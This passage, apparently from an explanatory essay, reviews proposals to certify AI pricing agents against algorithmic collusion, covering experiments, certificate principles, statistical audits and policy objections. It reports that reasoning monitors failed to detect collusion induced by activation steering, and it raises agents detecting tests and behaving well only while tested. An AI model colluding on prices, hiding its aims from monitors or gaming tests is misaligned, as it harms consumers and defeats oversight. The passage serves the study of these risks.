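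A second experiment tested whether the written reasoning revealed collusion. The researchers changed the model's internal activity as it wrote, which pushed its prices up or down. Profits ranged from almost exactly the competitive level to 78% of the way from there to the monopoly level. When a language model read the reasoning, its estimate of the chance of collusion stayed between 32% and 34%, and a panel of seven models did no better.

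This finding is a serious warning against relying on an agent's stated reasons, but it comes from an artificial intervention. When the researchers openly told agents to collude, the agents' reasoning did change noticeably. Agents that drift into high prices on their own could fall anywhere between these two cases.

The paper leaves the full design of a certificate to others and sets out some principles:

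- The tests must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train for them.
- The examiner measures prices and profits, and the agent must charge close to the competitive price. Low profits alone are not enough, since an agent can also earn little by charging absurd prices.
- The agent faces varied opponents, including copies of itself and sellers known to collude or compete.
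- The certificate applies to a fixed prompt template, and further training or extra instructions cancel it.

Critics can object that simulated markets exaggerate the danger, because real ones have more sellers, changing costs and uncertain demand. The paper responds that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, and that nobody can measure supracompetitive profit in a real market without knowing demand. The second point supports simulation as a research method but weakens the case for a certificate, because the examiner would have to pass or fail agents in an invented market without being able to check whether the result carries over to real markets.

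Another objection is that the rule would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may legally follow a competitor's price. The paper replies that the law accepts such conduct in people only because it is rare and hard to prove. This is persuasive if agents coordinate more easily than human sellers, but the experiments include no human sellers for comparison.

The practical difficulties may be greater than the legal ones. A certificate for the model alone would be of little use, because prices also depend on the deployment configuration, as Bichler and colleagues found. A certificate for the exact configuration would lapse whenever a shop edited its prompt. Small firms might find repeated tests too expensive and buy a certified agent from a large supplier, so more competitors would use the same software. An agent might also detect the test and behave well only while being tested.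 The paper compares this with the Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

Some commentators oppose new rules, at least for now. R Street's *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing* counts more than 50 bills on AI pricing in 24 state legislatures last year and argues for leaving prices to market forces. SCOCAblog accepts that algorithmic coordination harms consumers but considers waiting the most realistic course while the tools change so quickly. The certification paper counters that competition won't drive out software that raises its users' profits, and that enforcement after the event needs evidence these agents may not leave. This argument is strongest for markets with few sellers. Waiting does less harm where a determined competitor can undercut the others, as the conventional program did in Bichler and colleagues' simulations.

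An audit of real decisions would avoid relying on an invented market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator apply a statistical test to the data that a pricing algorithm collects. Roughly, the test checks whether the seller persistently passed up profit. In the two-seller market, a seller fails the audit if it stays at $1.92 for hundreds of periods while its data show that a lower price would have earned more, regardless of what is in its prompt or reasoning. However, the audit comes after customers have paid the high prices, and it needs enough variation in prices to estimate what the alternatives would have earned. An agent that is merely bad at pricing could also fail, because it too passes up profit.

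CyberScoop describes a draft bill from US Senator Mark Warner under which the FTC would certify independent bodies to vet companies that supply AI agents. These bodies would check security and identity, so a certified company's agent could still overvalue the hotel rooms it books.
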